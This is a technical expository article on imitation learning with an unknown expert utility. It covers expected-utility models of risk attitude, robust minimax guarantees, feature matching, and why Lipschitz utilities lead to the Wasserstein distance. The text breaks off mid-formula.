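# Imitating an expert whose utility is unknown, with guarantees for every Lipschitz utility

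## Rewards, utilities and demonstrations

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine to do a task from recorded examples of an expert doing it. The expert is usually a person and sometimes an existing controller. The imitator is the rule of behaviour that the training produces. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) argue that showing a robot what to do can be easier or safer than programming the behaviour, writing a cost function for it, or letting the robot find it by trial and error.

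Demonstrations record what an expert did but not why. A driver who always takes the slow road to the airport may dislike motorways, or may accept a trip that is ten minutes longer on average to be sure of catching the plane. An imitator should do well according to how the driver values the outcomes, but nobody has written that valuation down. One approach is to look for a single policy that does nearly as well as the expert under every plausible valuation. Stating that aim precisely requires some terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions to collect reward over time.

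### The decision problem

The standard model is the finite-horizon Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state and a horizon of H steps. At step h, the agent in state s picks an action a, collects a fixed reward r_h(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to the next state s′ with probability p_h(s′ | s, a). The process is Markov because these probabilities depend only on the current step, state and action. One run of H steps is an episode, and its sequence of states and actions is a trajectory.

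The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards,

G = r_1(s_1, a_1) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H),

so it lies between 0 and H. (Many textbooks shrink later rewards by a discount factor. With a fixed number of steps there is no need to.)

A policy is a rule, possibly randomized, for choosing actions. A Markovian policy depends only on the current state and step, while a history-dependent policy may also depend on earlier events, such as how much reward the agent has collected so far. Because transitions are random, the same policy can produce different returns each time it is run. Its return distribution gives the probability of each return g, and the mean of that distribution is the expected return.

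Suppose a traveller chooses between two routes, with H = 10. The safe route gives a reward of 0.5 on each of the ten steps, so its return is always 5. On the risky route, a fair coin is tossed before the first of these steps. Heads gives a reward of 1 on every step and tails gives 0, so the return is 10 or 0 with equal probability. (Counting the initial choice and coin toss would make eleven steps, but H counts only the ten that follow.) Although the two return distributions have the same mean, 5, the expert always takes the safe route.

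### What a return is worth to the expert

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return. By that standard the two routes tie, and the expert's consistent preference is an accident of tie-breaking. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, add a second ingredient, a utility function U that converts a return into its value for the agent. Their expert picks a policy that maximises

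E[U(G)],

the average of the utility over the policy's return distribution. The reward defines the task: which states and actions count as progress, and how much. The utility represents the attitude to risk. They want the two separate for a practical reason, since a risk attitude learned on one task could then help to predict the same person's choices on another. Nor can one in general get the same effect by adjusting the rewards. U applies to the total, so the value of one more unit depends on how much the agent already has, and r_h(s, a) contains no record of that.

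Lazzati and Metelli require U to be continuous and strictly increasing, with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. Fixing the endpoints loses no generality, because replacing U with aU + b, where a > 0, transforms every policy's expected utility in the same way and preserves the ranking of policies.

On that scale, the risky route has expected utility ½U(0) + ½U(10) = 5, whatever values U takes in between, and the safe route has utility U(5). The safe route is therefore better if U(5) is above 5, and the risky route is better if it is below 5. The three utilities below are illustrations chosen for easy arithmetic.

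| Utility on [0, 10] | Shape | Safe route | Risky route | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U(G) = G | linear | 5 | 5 | none |
| U(G) = 2G − G²/10 | concave | 7.5 | 5 | safe |
| U(G) = G²/10 | convex | 2.5 | 5 | risky |

A concave utility flattens as the return grows, so the first five units are worth more than the next five, and a gamble that risks the first five to win the next five is not worth taking. More generally, a concave U satisfies E[U(G)] ≤ U(E[G]) by Jensen's inequality, so the agent is risk-averse, meaning that it never prefers a gamble to receiving the gamble's average for certain. A convex U reverses the inequality and makes the agent risk-seeking. With a linear U, the expected utility is a rescaled expected return, and the agent is risk-neutral. However, the expert's choice of the safe route implies only that U(5) is at least 5, which is true of many utilities, including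 some that are not concave.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that when transitions are deterministic, the policies maximising E[U(G)] are exactly those maximising the expected return, so the expert's attitude to risk doesn't matter. Each deterministic policy then produces one trajectory with one return G, and its expected utility is simply U(G). Since U is strictly increasing, the trajectory with the highest return also has the highest utility for every expert. Randomising over trajectories can't improve on it. If the coin on the risky route always landed heads, for example, that route would return 10 for certain, and even the most risk-averse expert would take it.

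It matters that U is strictly increasing, because if it were flat above 5, the agent would be indifferent between 5 and 10 and might settle for 5. But within the class that Lazzati and Metelli allow, no number of demonstrations in a deterministic environment gives any information about U.

### Why the expert may look at the past

Because of risk attitudes, a policy may have to depend on the reward already collected as well as the current state. In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, someone arrives at the same state with either nothing or €1,000 in hand, then chooses between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to take the sure money when they have nothing and to gamble when they have the €1,000.

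A single utility can lead an expert to take the sure money when starting from nothing and to gamble when starting from €1,000. As an example with numbers not taken from the paper, suppose the choice is between a sure €50 and an even chance of €150 or nothing, and U is the square root of the final amount. Starting from nothing, the sure option has utility √50 ≈ 7.07 and the gamble has expected utility ½√150 ≈ 6.12, so the expert takes the sure money. Starting from €1,000, the sure option has utility √1,050 ≈ 32.40 and the gamble has expected utility ½√1,000 + ½√1,150 ≈ 32.77, so the expert gambles. A policy that ignores the running total cannot make both choices.

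Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step problem with monetary rewards, varying the state, the step and the money collected so far. Ten of the 15 gave answers that no Markovian policy could reproduce. The sample is small and rather unusual, and the result supports history dependence more than expected utility as such, because any model in which people respond to their running total would pass the same test. The better argument for expected utility is probably theoretical. Choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery over returns, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice represents preferences over lotteries by expected utility. Whether real experts are that consistent is an empirical question, and rival models exist, some based on prospect theory and some on the average of the worst outcomes.

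### Inferring the objective or copying the behaviour

There are two things one might want from a set of demonstrations: the objective behind them, or a policy that performs as well.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the finite-horizon version of Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the input is a decision process without a reward, together with the expert's policy, and a solution is any reward that makes this policy optimal. They add that humans tend to be uncomfortable describing their intent and much more comfortable demonstrating what they take to be the right behaviour. A recovered reward can help explain the expert's choices, and one can use it to train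 an agent when the environment changes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes another motive from Ng and Russell, that a reward is often a "much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy.

Demonstrations rarely determine a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it explains any demonstration. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and proposed heuristics for choosing among the candidate rewards. The same kind of ambiguity arises when the reward is known and the utility U must be inferred.

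In the sense that matters for the guarantee, imitation learning means learning a policy from N expert trajectories. The usual goal is a policy whose expected return is close to the expert's. Usage varies. Gammelli and colleagues count inverse reinforcement learning as a branch of imitation learning, since one can optimise a learned reward to get a policy. Their other branch is behaviour cloning, which fits a mapping from states to actions directly, as in supervised learning.

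An imitator can perform as well as an expert without identifying the expert's objective. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered tasks like driving, where it is hard to write down how to trade off the various things a driver wants. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. The expected return is then the same weighted sum of the expected feature totals, so an imitator that matches the expert's expected totals also matches its expected return, whatever the weights are.

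This pattern concerns only averages. In the two-route problem, a policy that takes the risky route has the same expected return as the expert, so it is a perfect imitation by the usual criterion. But an expert with the concave utility from the table would value it at 5 instead of 7.5.

Copying the expert's actions works in the two-route problem, because there is only one choice to copy, but it can fail when the expert's choices depend on the past. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, point out that most existing algorithms look for a Markovian policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure, the probability of each state and action at each step. Such a policy matches the expert's expected return, but the rest of its return distribution can still differ from the expert's.

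In the €1,000 example, suppose that chance alone decides whether the expert arrives with nothing or with €1,000, at even odds. The expert gambles in half of all episodes. A Markovian imitator with the right occupancy measure also gambles half the time, but regardless of how much money it has. Both average €562.50, but the expert never goes home with nothing, while the imitator does in one episode out of eight. Lazzati and Metelli therefore propose matching the expert's whole return distribution, with closeness measured by the Wasserstein distance.

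### Lipschitz functions

How much a mismatch in returns can cost the expert depends on how sharply U responds to them. If utility could leap at some particular return, then two policies with almost the same returns might have very different values. Lipschitz continuity rules this out by capping the steepness. A function U is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of returns x and y,

|U(x) − U(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|.

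Two straight lines with slopes L and −L through a point on the graph of U form a bow tie that opens to the left and right. If U is L-Lipschitz, the whole graph lies inside this bow tie, whichever point is chosen.

If a utility is L-Lipschitz, one more unit of return adds at most L units of utility. The linear utility in the table is 1-Lipschitz. The concave and convex ones are both 2-Lipschitz on [0, 10], since their slopes range from 0 to 2. The concave utility is steepest at a return of 0, and the convex one at a return of 10.

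The square-root utility from the €1,000 example is continuous and strictly increasing, but it isn't L-Lipschitz for any L if returns can be zero. Raising the return from 0 to 0.01 increases the utility by 0.1, ten times the change in the return. Raising it from 0 to 0.0001 increases the utility by 0.01, a hundred times the change, and this ratio grows without bound as the step shrinks.

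## Stating a guarantee that holds for every candidate utility

A natural way to imitate an expert with an unknown utility is to infer the utility from the demonstrations, then compute the best policy for it. But many utilities usually fit. Write J_U(π) for the expected utility of policy π, and π_E for the expert's policy. Lazzati and Metelli call U compatible with π_E if π_E is optimal under it:

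J_U(π_E) = max_π J_U(π).

In the two-route problem, the compatible utilities are those with U(5) ≥ 5, and recording the same expert for another year wouldn't narrow that set.

### Optimising the wrong candidate

Lazzati and Metelli prove four propositions (4.1 to 4.4) about the harm this ambiguity can cause. Each establishes that a bad case exists, but not how common such cases are. The bad cases aren't exotic, though, since small changes to the two-route problem, which isn't in the paper, produce every kind of failure. The table gives expected utilities for two compatible candidates, the linear U(G) = G and the concave U(G) = 2G − G²/10.

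| Environment | Linear, safe route | Linear, risky route | Concave, safe route | Concave, risky route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Coin lands heads 60% of the time | 5 | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Safe route pays 0.4 per step | 4 | 5 | 6.4 | 5 |

By Proposition 4.1, two utilities can both fit the old behaviour and yet share no optimal policy once the transition probabilities change. With the biased coin, for instance, the linear agent must take the risky route and the concave agent must take the safe one. The same can happen when the reward changes (Proposition 4.2), as in the last row of the table. Compatible utilities can also assign different values to a policy in the original environment. For Proposition 4.4, Lazzati and Metelli construct two that differ by 1 in their valuation of some policy. In the first row of the table, the valuations of the safe route differ by 2.5.

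Proposition 4.3 matters most for imitation. It gives an environment, an expert and two compatible utilities, U₁ and U₂. For every sufficiently small ε ≥ 0, some policy in that environment falls exactly ε short of the optimum under U₁ but at least 1 short under U₂. The two-route problem shows this for ε = 0, since the risky route is optimal under the linear utility but falls 2.5 short of the optimum under the concave one.

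The same loss can occur without a tie, so breaking ties in the expert's favour is not enough to prevent it. Suppose the inferred utility has U(5) = 5.01, which makes the risky route worse by 0.01. A planner that works from estimated probabilities can easily miss a difference that small and return the risky route anyway, and an expert with the concave utility still loses 2.5.

The expert's policy π_E is optimal under every compatible utility, so the loss comes from discarding the demonstrations after inferring a utility from them. Lazzati and Metelli note in a footnote that someone who only wants to imitate the expert can try to learn π_E without inferring a utility.

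### Three kinds of guarantee

The imitator's shortfall under U is J_U(π_E) − J_U(π), which is positive when the imitator does worse than the expert under U.

A single-utility guarantee bounds the shortfall under one assumed utility Û:

J_Û(π_E) − J_Û(π) ≤ ε.

This is what one gets by inferring a utility and optimising it, and Proposition 4.3 shows how little it can be worth if Û is wrong. An average guarantee starts from a prior, a probability distribution over utilities, and bounds the mean shortfall:

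E_{U∼prior}[J_U(π_E) − J_U(π)] ≤ ε.

A uniform guarantee requires the shortfall to be at most ε for every U in a class 𝒰. The policy with the best such guarantee solves a minimax problem,

min_π max_{U∈𝒰} [J_U(π_E) − J_U(π)].

The learner must first choose one policy, which is then judged by the utility that is worst for it. If a different policy could be chosen for each U, the guarantee would be true but useless. The policy that optimises U does at least as well as the expert, but the learner would need to know U to find it.

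Demonstrations are random, so any guarantee can fail on an unlucky dataset. Under a uniform guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ over the datasets, the shortfall is small for all U in 𝒰 at once. A guarantee for each utility separately is weaker. Even if 95% of datasets are good for any given utility, the bad 5% could differ from one utility to the next, and with enough utilities nearly every dataset might be bad for at least one of them.

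The minimax problem compares the imitator with the expert rather than with the best policy for each U. To see why, suppose 𝒰 contains the concave utility above and the convex utility G²/10, under which the safe route is worth 2.5 and the risky one 5. A policy that takes the risky route with probability q falls short of the optimum by 2.5q under the concave utility and by 2.5(1 − q) under the convex one. The worst-case loss is smallest at q = ½, where it is 1.25, and no amount of data can reduce it further. A perfect copy of the expert, however, has zero shortfall relative to the expert under every utility.

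If the expert really is optimal under the true utility, this comparison gives up nothing, because the expert's value is then the optimum. So a uniform guarantee over any class that contains the true utility makes the imitator nearly optimal for the expert's actual purposes. Nobody has to work out which members of the class are compatible. (The class here will consist of Lipschitz functions.)

### What a prior can guarantee

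If the learner cannot learn more about U, a guarantee on average over a prior is just a guarantee for a single utility, the prior's average Ū. This follows from a short calculation, not taken from the literature. Expected utility is linear in U, so averaging J_U(π) over the prior gives J_Ū(π).

Bounding the average shortfall by ε does offer some protection for each candidate. If the prior contains only compatible utilities, no shortfall is negative, so a utility with prior probability w has a shortfall of at most ε/w. With probability 0.99 on the linear utility and 0.01 on the concave one, the risky route has a seemingly harmless average shortfall of 0.025, but its shortfall is 0.025/0.01 = 2.5 if the concave utility is the true one.

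Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a more ambitious guarantee of this kind. The agent knows neither the environment nor the reward, but at any step it can let an advisor who knows both choose the action. The agent has a prior over a countable set of hypotheses, each consisting of an environment and a reward. Kosoy proves that if the truth is among them, the agent attains nearly all of the achievable value as its planning horizon grows. The division by w shows why a result about the average loss can extend to every hypothesis with positive probability, since if the average loss tends to zero, so does the loss under each of them. But the speed depends on the prior, as Kosoy points out, and no single bound covers all the hypotheses at a given horizon.

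The theorem also makes strong assumptions about the advisor. Kosoy's later summary in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* is that the advisor "had to choose the optimal action with maximal likelihood". The advisor can make mistakes, but the resulting loss must shrink as the planning horizon t grows. If the loss per delegated action is about 1/β(t), β(t) must grow faster than t^(2/3).

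A comment under the original post explains the exponent. The agent acts alone when it expects to lose less than about 1/(β(t)·t^(1/3)). Over t rounds, these losses add up to t^(2/3)/β(t). The agent also delegates at most about t^(2/3) times, losing 1/β(t) each time, for the same total. Both totals vanish only if β(t) grows faster than t^(2/3).

The advisor must also be extremely averse to corruption, such as someone tampering with the channel between advisor and agent. It has to behave as though the agent would follow the worst possible policy after any corruption. Kosoy calls the whole assumption "unrealistically strong". When the agent can observe the reward, it is enough to make the much weaker assumption that the advisor avoids catastrophic actions and gives some positive probability to a nearly optimal action. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) bounds the agent's total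 loss in that easier setting, for finitely many hypotheses, states and actions.

### Matching features instead of finding the reward

Uniform guarantees have a longer history for unknown rewards than for unknown utilities. The feature-matching argument of Abbeel and Ng is an early example, and a short proof shows how close the match must be. Write their reward as R(s) = w·φ(s), with k features in φ(s), each between 0 and 1, and unknown weights w whose absolute values sum to at most 1. With a discount factor γ < 1, let

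μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

be the discounted feature totals that π collects on average, so that the value of π is w·μ(π).

Now suppose that the imitator's totals lie within a Euclidean distance ε of the expert's. For every permitted w,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ(π_E)‖₂ ≤ ε.

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because the Euclidean length ‖w‖₂ is never more than the sum of the absolute weights, which is at most 1. The policy doesn't depend on w, so the same policy works for every w.

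To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng keep a list of policies. In each round they look for the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, then compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the list. They stop when the margin is at most ε. The imitator then draws one policy from the list at the start of each episode, with probabilities chosen to bring its average feature totals as close as possible to the expert's. The weights found in these rounds needn't resemble the true ones.

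The expert's totals have to come from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng show that

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories are enough for the imitator to come within ε of the expert, with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true weights are. If the true reward isn't quite a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is proportional to the largest error in the fit.

### As close as the expert, or at least as good

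The feature-matching bound has an absolute value in it, so the imitator can't do much better than the expert either. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, note that the imitator will do almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". They replace matching with a zero-sum game,

v* = max_ψ min_w [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ(π_E)],

in which the learner picks a mixed policy ψ, a lottery over deterministic policies drawn once per episode, and an opponent picks the weights. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, which amounts to knowing for each feature whether more of it is good or bad.

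The proof that v* is at least zero reverses the quantifiers by fixing the weights before the learner chooses a policy. The learner then faces an ordinary decision problem with a known reward. Some deterministic policy is optimal for this problem and therefore at least as good as the expert. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the order of play doesn't change the value of this type of game, so there is also a single mixed policy that is at least as good as the expert for all weights.

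The mixing is essential. Suppose that one route scores 1 for comfort and 0 for speed, another scores 0 and 1, and the expert tosses a coin between them. For any weights, one of the two routes is worth at least the expert's ½. But either route alone is worth 0 under some weights, and only the coin toss is worth ½ under all of them. (This example isn't Syed and Schapire's.)

On each iteration, Syed and Schapire's algorithm computes a policy for the reward given by the current feature weights, then lowers the relative weight of features on which the learner is doing well compared with the expert. The final policy chooses uniformly at random among all the policies computed. With high probability its value is at least the expert's plus v* − ε, so the learner can beat the expert when v* is positive. The number of demonstrations needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features. With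 1,000 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, and ignoring computational error, the formula in Abbeel and Ng's theorem gives about 2.1 million trajectories, while Syed and Schapire's gives roughly 20,000. Syed and Schapire believe that their analysis would also reduce the count for the older algorithm, so the improvement probably comes more from the proof than from the method.

For utilities, the corresponding distinction is between a small shortfall, J_U(π_E) − J_U(π) ≤ ε, and a small gap in either direction, |J_U(π_E) − J_U(π)| ≤ ε. Suppose a third road to the airport has a guaranteed return of 6. It has higher utility than the safe route under every strictly increasing utility function, so an imitator that takes it has no shortfall under any of them, although its gap under the linear utility is 1. This is an improvement if the expert had never heard of the road. But if the expert knew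 about it and avoided it because it passes a school, the reward omits something the expert cares about. No strictly increasing utility would then be compatible with the expert's choice, and taking the third road might not be an improvement.

Staying close to the expert has a drawback when the learner can't copy the expert exactly. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the learner can't. The weights that best separate the two will then be those that reward stars, and a learner trained on them may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. So if the class contains objectives that nobody cares about, guarding against the worst case may lead the learner to sacrifice the ones that matter.

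### Every bounded reward

Hand-picked features can be dropped altogether. Lazzati and Metelli, in their work on return distributions, state the robust form of ordinary imitation as

min_π max_r |J_r(π_E) − J_r(π)|,

where J_r(π) is the expected return under reward r, and r ranges over all functions of state, action and step with values between 0 and 1. They credit earlier work, including Abbeel and Ng's, with showing that this essentially reduces to matching the expert's occupancy measure.

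The reduction takes two lines. Write d_h^π(s, a) for the occupancy measure of π at step h, and d_h^E(s, a) for the expert's. Then

J_r(π_E) − J_r(π) = Σ_h Σ_{s,a} r_h(s, a) · [d_h^E(s, a) − d_h^π(s, a)].

The worst reward is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 elsewhere. At each step this adds up the expert's excess probability, which is exactly the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures. The largest possible gap is therefore the sum of these distances over the H steps. (Reversing the sign of the gap gives the same number, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1.)

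Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) reaches the same conclusion from inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose we want a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. Each equality constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a penalty for violating it, and these multipliers form the cost function that inverse reinforcement learning recovers. Planning against that cost function then leads back to the policy that matches the expert. On this view, the learned cost can enforce the match whether or not it is what the expert had in mind.

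All of this covers many rewards but only one attitude to risk, since J_r is an expected return. With a known reward and an unknown utility, the return distribution takes the place of the occupancy measure. With η_π for the return distribution of π,

J_U(π_E) − J_U(π) = Σ_g U(g) · [η_{π_E}(g) − η_π(g)].

This expression is linear in U, just as the earlier one was linear in r. How closely the two return distributions must agree, and in what sense, depends on which functions U are in the class.

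### The price of covering a class of rewards

Recent theory gives a fairly precise account of what uniformity over rewards costs. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, bound the largest shortfall over a reward class ℛ. The learner has N expert trajectories and can also practise in the environment without seeing rewards. When no reward in the class adds up to more than 1 per episode, it is enough, up to logarithmic factors, to have

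N ≈ V·log|ℛ|/ε² + log|ℛ|/ε,

where V is the largest variance of the expert's return under any reward in the class. (For infinite classes, the number of rewards needed to approximate all the others replaces |ℛ|.) Squaring the number of candidate rewards only doubles the number of demonstrations. Their lower bound, of order V/ε², shows that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on variance and accuracy, though it leaves open whether the logarithm is necessary.

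They also tested a neural-network version with 64 expert trajectories per task. On a simulated humanoid it scored 5,816, against 5,885 for the expert and 343 for behaviour cloning. The gap was much smaller on two simpler robots. These scores are average rewards on a single task, so they are weak evidence about the worst case over a class.

A small reward class doesn't help a learner that doesn't know how the environment works. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) constructs a family of two-step environments that all share one known reward. The learner still needs to see what the expert does in rarely visited states, because it can't work out from the reward alone which action works there. In the analysis by Li and colleagues, not knowing the environment increases the number of practice episodes, which grows with the size of the class of possible transition models.

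In some newer results, error falls as 1/n in the number of demonstrations n, compared with 1/√n in older bounds, but the newer results measure error differently. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, prove a 1/n rate for an objective with added penalties on the reward and the policy, and explain why this doesn't contradict the lower bounds for ordinary imitation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that are linear in known features and an objective that favours some randomness in choosing actions. They prove the 1/n rate for the squared error in the weights and for the excess Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the imitator's distribution over whole trajectories is from the expert's.

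A divergence of order 1/n implies, by Pinsker's inequality, that the probabilities of any event differ by at most order 1/√n. Since the return is a function of the trajectory, the expected utilities would also be close, for every utility with values between 0 and H. But the bound covers only the excess over the divergence of the best policy that some reward in the class can induce, and all of these policies are Markovian. If the expert gambles only when €1,000 ahead, and the state doesn't record the running total, part of the divergence remains however many demonstrations there are.

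## Choosing the class of utilities, and why Lipschitz continuity

The class of all functions is too large for a uniform guarantee. If the two return distributions differ at all, some U gives the expert a higher expected utility than the imitator, and scaling up that U makes the gap arbitrarily large. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, study distances between distributions defined as the largest difference in expectation over a chosen class of functions. They note that when the class contains every function, the distance is zero between identical distributions and infinite between any others.

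A useful class therefore has to limit either the values of U or its steepness. Limiting the steepness gives a distance that is easy to compute and stays small when the imitator's returns differ only slightly from the expert's.

### The worst gap as an area

Let F_E(x) be the probability that the expert's return is at most x, and F_π(x) the same for the imitator. These are the cumulative distribution functions of the two returns. An L-Lipschitz utility has a slope U′(x) at almost every x, always between −L and L, and adding up the slopes recovers the function. Working down from the top of the range,

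U(g) = U(H) − ∫_g^H U′(x) dx.

A point x contributes to this integral exactly when g ≤ x. Averaged over a policy's returns, the slope at x therefore has weight F(x):

E[U(G)] = U(H) − ∫_0^H U′(x) F(x) dx.

Subtracting the imitator's expected utility from the expert's removes the constant U(H) and leaves

J_U(π_E) − J_U(π) = ∫_0^H U′(x) · [F_π(x) − F_E(x)] dx.

Since the slope is never more than L in size, the gap is at most L times the integral of |F_π(x) − F_E(x)|. Some utility attains this bound, namely the one with slope L wherever F_π is above F_E and slope −L wherever it is below. So

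max over L-Lipschitz U of [J_U(π_E) − J_U(π)] = L · W,

where W = ∫_0^H |F_π(x) − F_E(x)| dx

is the Wasserstein distance, the area between the two curves. Taking the absolute value of the gap changes nothing, because −U is L-Lipschitz whenever U is.

The same number also has a description in terms of transport. Treat the expert's return distribution as a pile of earth and the imitator's as the shape it should take. W is the smallest average distance that the earth has to travel. On the line, the cheapest plan matches returns by rank, moving the expert's worst 1% of episodes to the imitator's worst 1%, and so on upwards. If Q_E(u) and Q_π(u) are the returns at rank u, with 0 the worst and 1 the best, then

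W = ∫_0^1 |Q_E(u) − Q_π(u)| du.

Moving probability a distance d changes the expected utility by at most Ld per unit of probability moved, which gives the upper bound again without calculus. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, the two descriptions agree in much more general spaces, which allows similar arguments for Lipschitz functions of states and actions.

A bound proportional to W requires the utility to be Lipschitz continuous. Suppose one policy always returns x and another always returns y. The distance W between them is |x − y|, and the gap in utility is |U(x) − U(y)|. If the gap is at most C times the distance for every x and y, then U is C-Lipschitz by definition. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) proves that the bound holds with constant C if and only if U is C-Lipschitz.

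### The two routes again

The expert's safe route always returns 5, so F_E jumps from 0 to 1 at 5. If the imitator takes the risky route, F_π is ½ between 0 and 10. The curves are ½ apart over that interval, so the area between them is ½ · 10 = 5. To turn the expert's distribution into the imitator's, transport moves half of the probability from 5 to 0 and the other half from 5 to 10, an average distance of 5.

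With L = 2, the worst gap is therefore 10. F_π is above F_E below 5 and under it above 5, so the worst utility has slope 2 up to 5 and slope −2 after that. Up to a constant, this is

U(x) = −2|x − 5|,

which gives the expert 0 and the imitator −10.

But nobody who understands the return as a sum of rewards would have this utility, since under it a return of 10 is as bad as a return of 0. If U must be increasing, its slope cannot go below zero, and the most damaging choice is slope 2 up to 5 and slope 0 from there on. That function is

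U(x) = min(2x, 10).

The expert gets 10 and the imitator gets ½ · 0 + ½ · 10 = 5, so the worst gap falls to 5. (If U must be strictly increasing, replacing the flat part with a slight enough upward slope brings the gap arbitrarily close to 5.) The concave utility used earlier, 2x − x²/10, has a gap of 2.5.

The factor of two is not a coincidence. For increasing utilities, only the part of the area where F_π is above F_E counts against the imitator. Call this part A. The remaining area is W − A, and the first part minus the second equals the expert's mean return minus the imitator's, m_E − m_π. Solving for A gives

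A = (W + m_E − m_π)/2.

When the two policies have the same mean return, requiring U to be increasing exactly halves the worst case. A learner that minimises W ignores this requirement and so overestimates the worst case, but only by a modest factor unless the imitator's mean return is well above the expert's.

### Limiting the values instead of the steepness

Other classes of utilities lead to other distances. If U is linear, only the difference in means matters, which is the criterion of ordinary imitation. If U can be any function with values between 0 and H, then by the same argument as for bounded rewards, the worst gap is H times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

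(Conventions differ by a factor of two. Sriperumbudur and colleagues define total variation with functions between −1 and 1, which makes it twice as large as in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey that uses functions between −½ and ½. The smaller version is the one used here.)

Between these lies the class of increasing functions with values between 0 and H. Every such function is a weighted average of threshold functions, which are worth 0 below some return t and H from t upwards. An average can't be worse than its worst member, so only thresholds need checking. The gap for a threshold is H times the difference between the two probabilities of falling short of it. Over the whole class, the worst shortfall is H times the largest amount by which F_π exceeds F_E. (The largest difference in either direction is the Kolmogorov distance.)

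The table compares these classes for H = 10, with an expert that always returns 5. One imitator takes the risky route, and the other always returns 4.99.

| Class of utilities | What determines the worst gap | Risky route | Always 4.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, slope at most 2 | difference in means | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2-Lipschitz | Wasserstein distance | 10 | 0.02 |
| 2-Lipschitz and increasing | area where F_π is above F_E | 5 | 0.02 |
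| Increasing, values from 0 to 10 | largest excess of F_π over F_E | 5 | 10 |
| Any function, values from 0 to 10 | total variation distance | 10 | 10 |

Only the two Lipschitz classes rank the imitators sensibly. Linear utilities do not account for risk. With arbitrary bounded functions, a return of 4.99 is no better an imitation of 5 than a coin toss between 0 and 10. If the bounded functions must also be increasing, 4.99 ranks below the coin toss, which reaches 5 or more half of the time.

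### What happens at a threshold

The last column uses a single utility, which is 10 for returns of at least 5 and 0 for lower returns. The expert always gets a utility of 10 and the imitator always gets 0, although their returns differ by only 0.01. Because this utility jumps at 5, it is not Lipschitz for any constant.

This exclusion matters because people do have thresholds. The driver who takes the slow road to the airport wants to be there before the gate closes, and arriving a minute late is much worse than arriving a minute early. Ávila Pires and colleagues include the probability of exceeding a target return in their list of objectives, and their method can optimise it when the agent knows the target and the problem has finitely many steps and no discounting. But an imitator that doesn't know the threshold, and whose returns are off by an unknown small amount, cannot guarantee anything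 about meeting it.

Their paper also has an example in which a jump defeats planning itself. In each round, the agent can stop and collect a reward of 1, or wait. Rewards shrink by a factor γ < 1 with every round of waiting, the process can go on forever, and the utility is 1 for any positive return and 0 otherwise. Stopping after n rounds gives a return of γⁿ, which is positive for every n, so waiting one more round never seems to cost anything. A policy that always finds waiting acceptable never stops, and its utility is 0. The returns γⁿ get arbitrarily close to 0 while their utility stays at 1, and the loss only appears in the limit. With a Lipschitz utility, the loss would have shown up gradually as the return fell. (They leave open whether Lipschitz continuity is strictly necessary for planning in problems without a fixed end.)

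A small Wasserstein distance still says something useful about thresholds, provided that the threshold can move a little. The argument is short and not taken from the papers. Let f rise in a straight line from 0 at t − w to 1 at t and be constant elsewhere. Its slope is at most 1/w, so the two policies' averages of f differ by at most W/w. Since f is 1 from t upwards and 0 below t − w,

P(imitator's return ≥ t − w) ≥ P(expert's return ≥ t) − W/w.

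If an expert always reaches 5, then with W = 0.01 and w = 0.1 its imitator reaches 4.9 at least 90% of the time. It is therefore safe enough for the driver to imitate someone who aims to arrive a few minutes before the gate closes, but not someone who always arrives at the last second.

### Why total variation can be too expensive

One might ask for closeness in total variation anyway, since it would cover thresholds and everything else of bounded size. Lazzati and Metelli show that the price can be exorbitant. In Theorem 3.1 of their work on return distributions, they construct a problem with S states and H steps, and an expert for it, such that after

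N = (S − 1)^(H − 1) − 1

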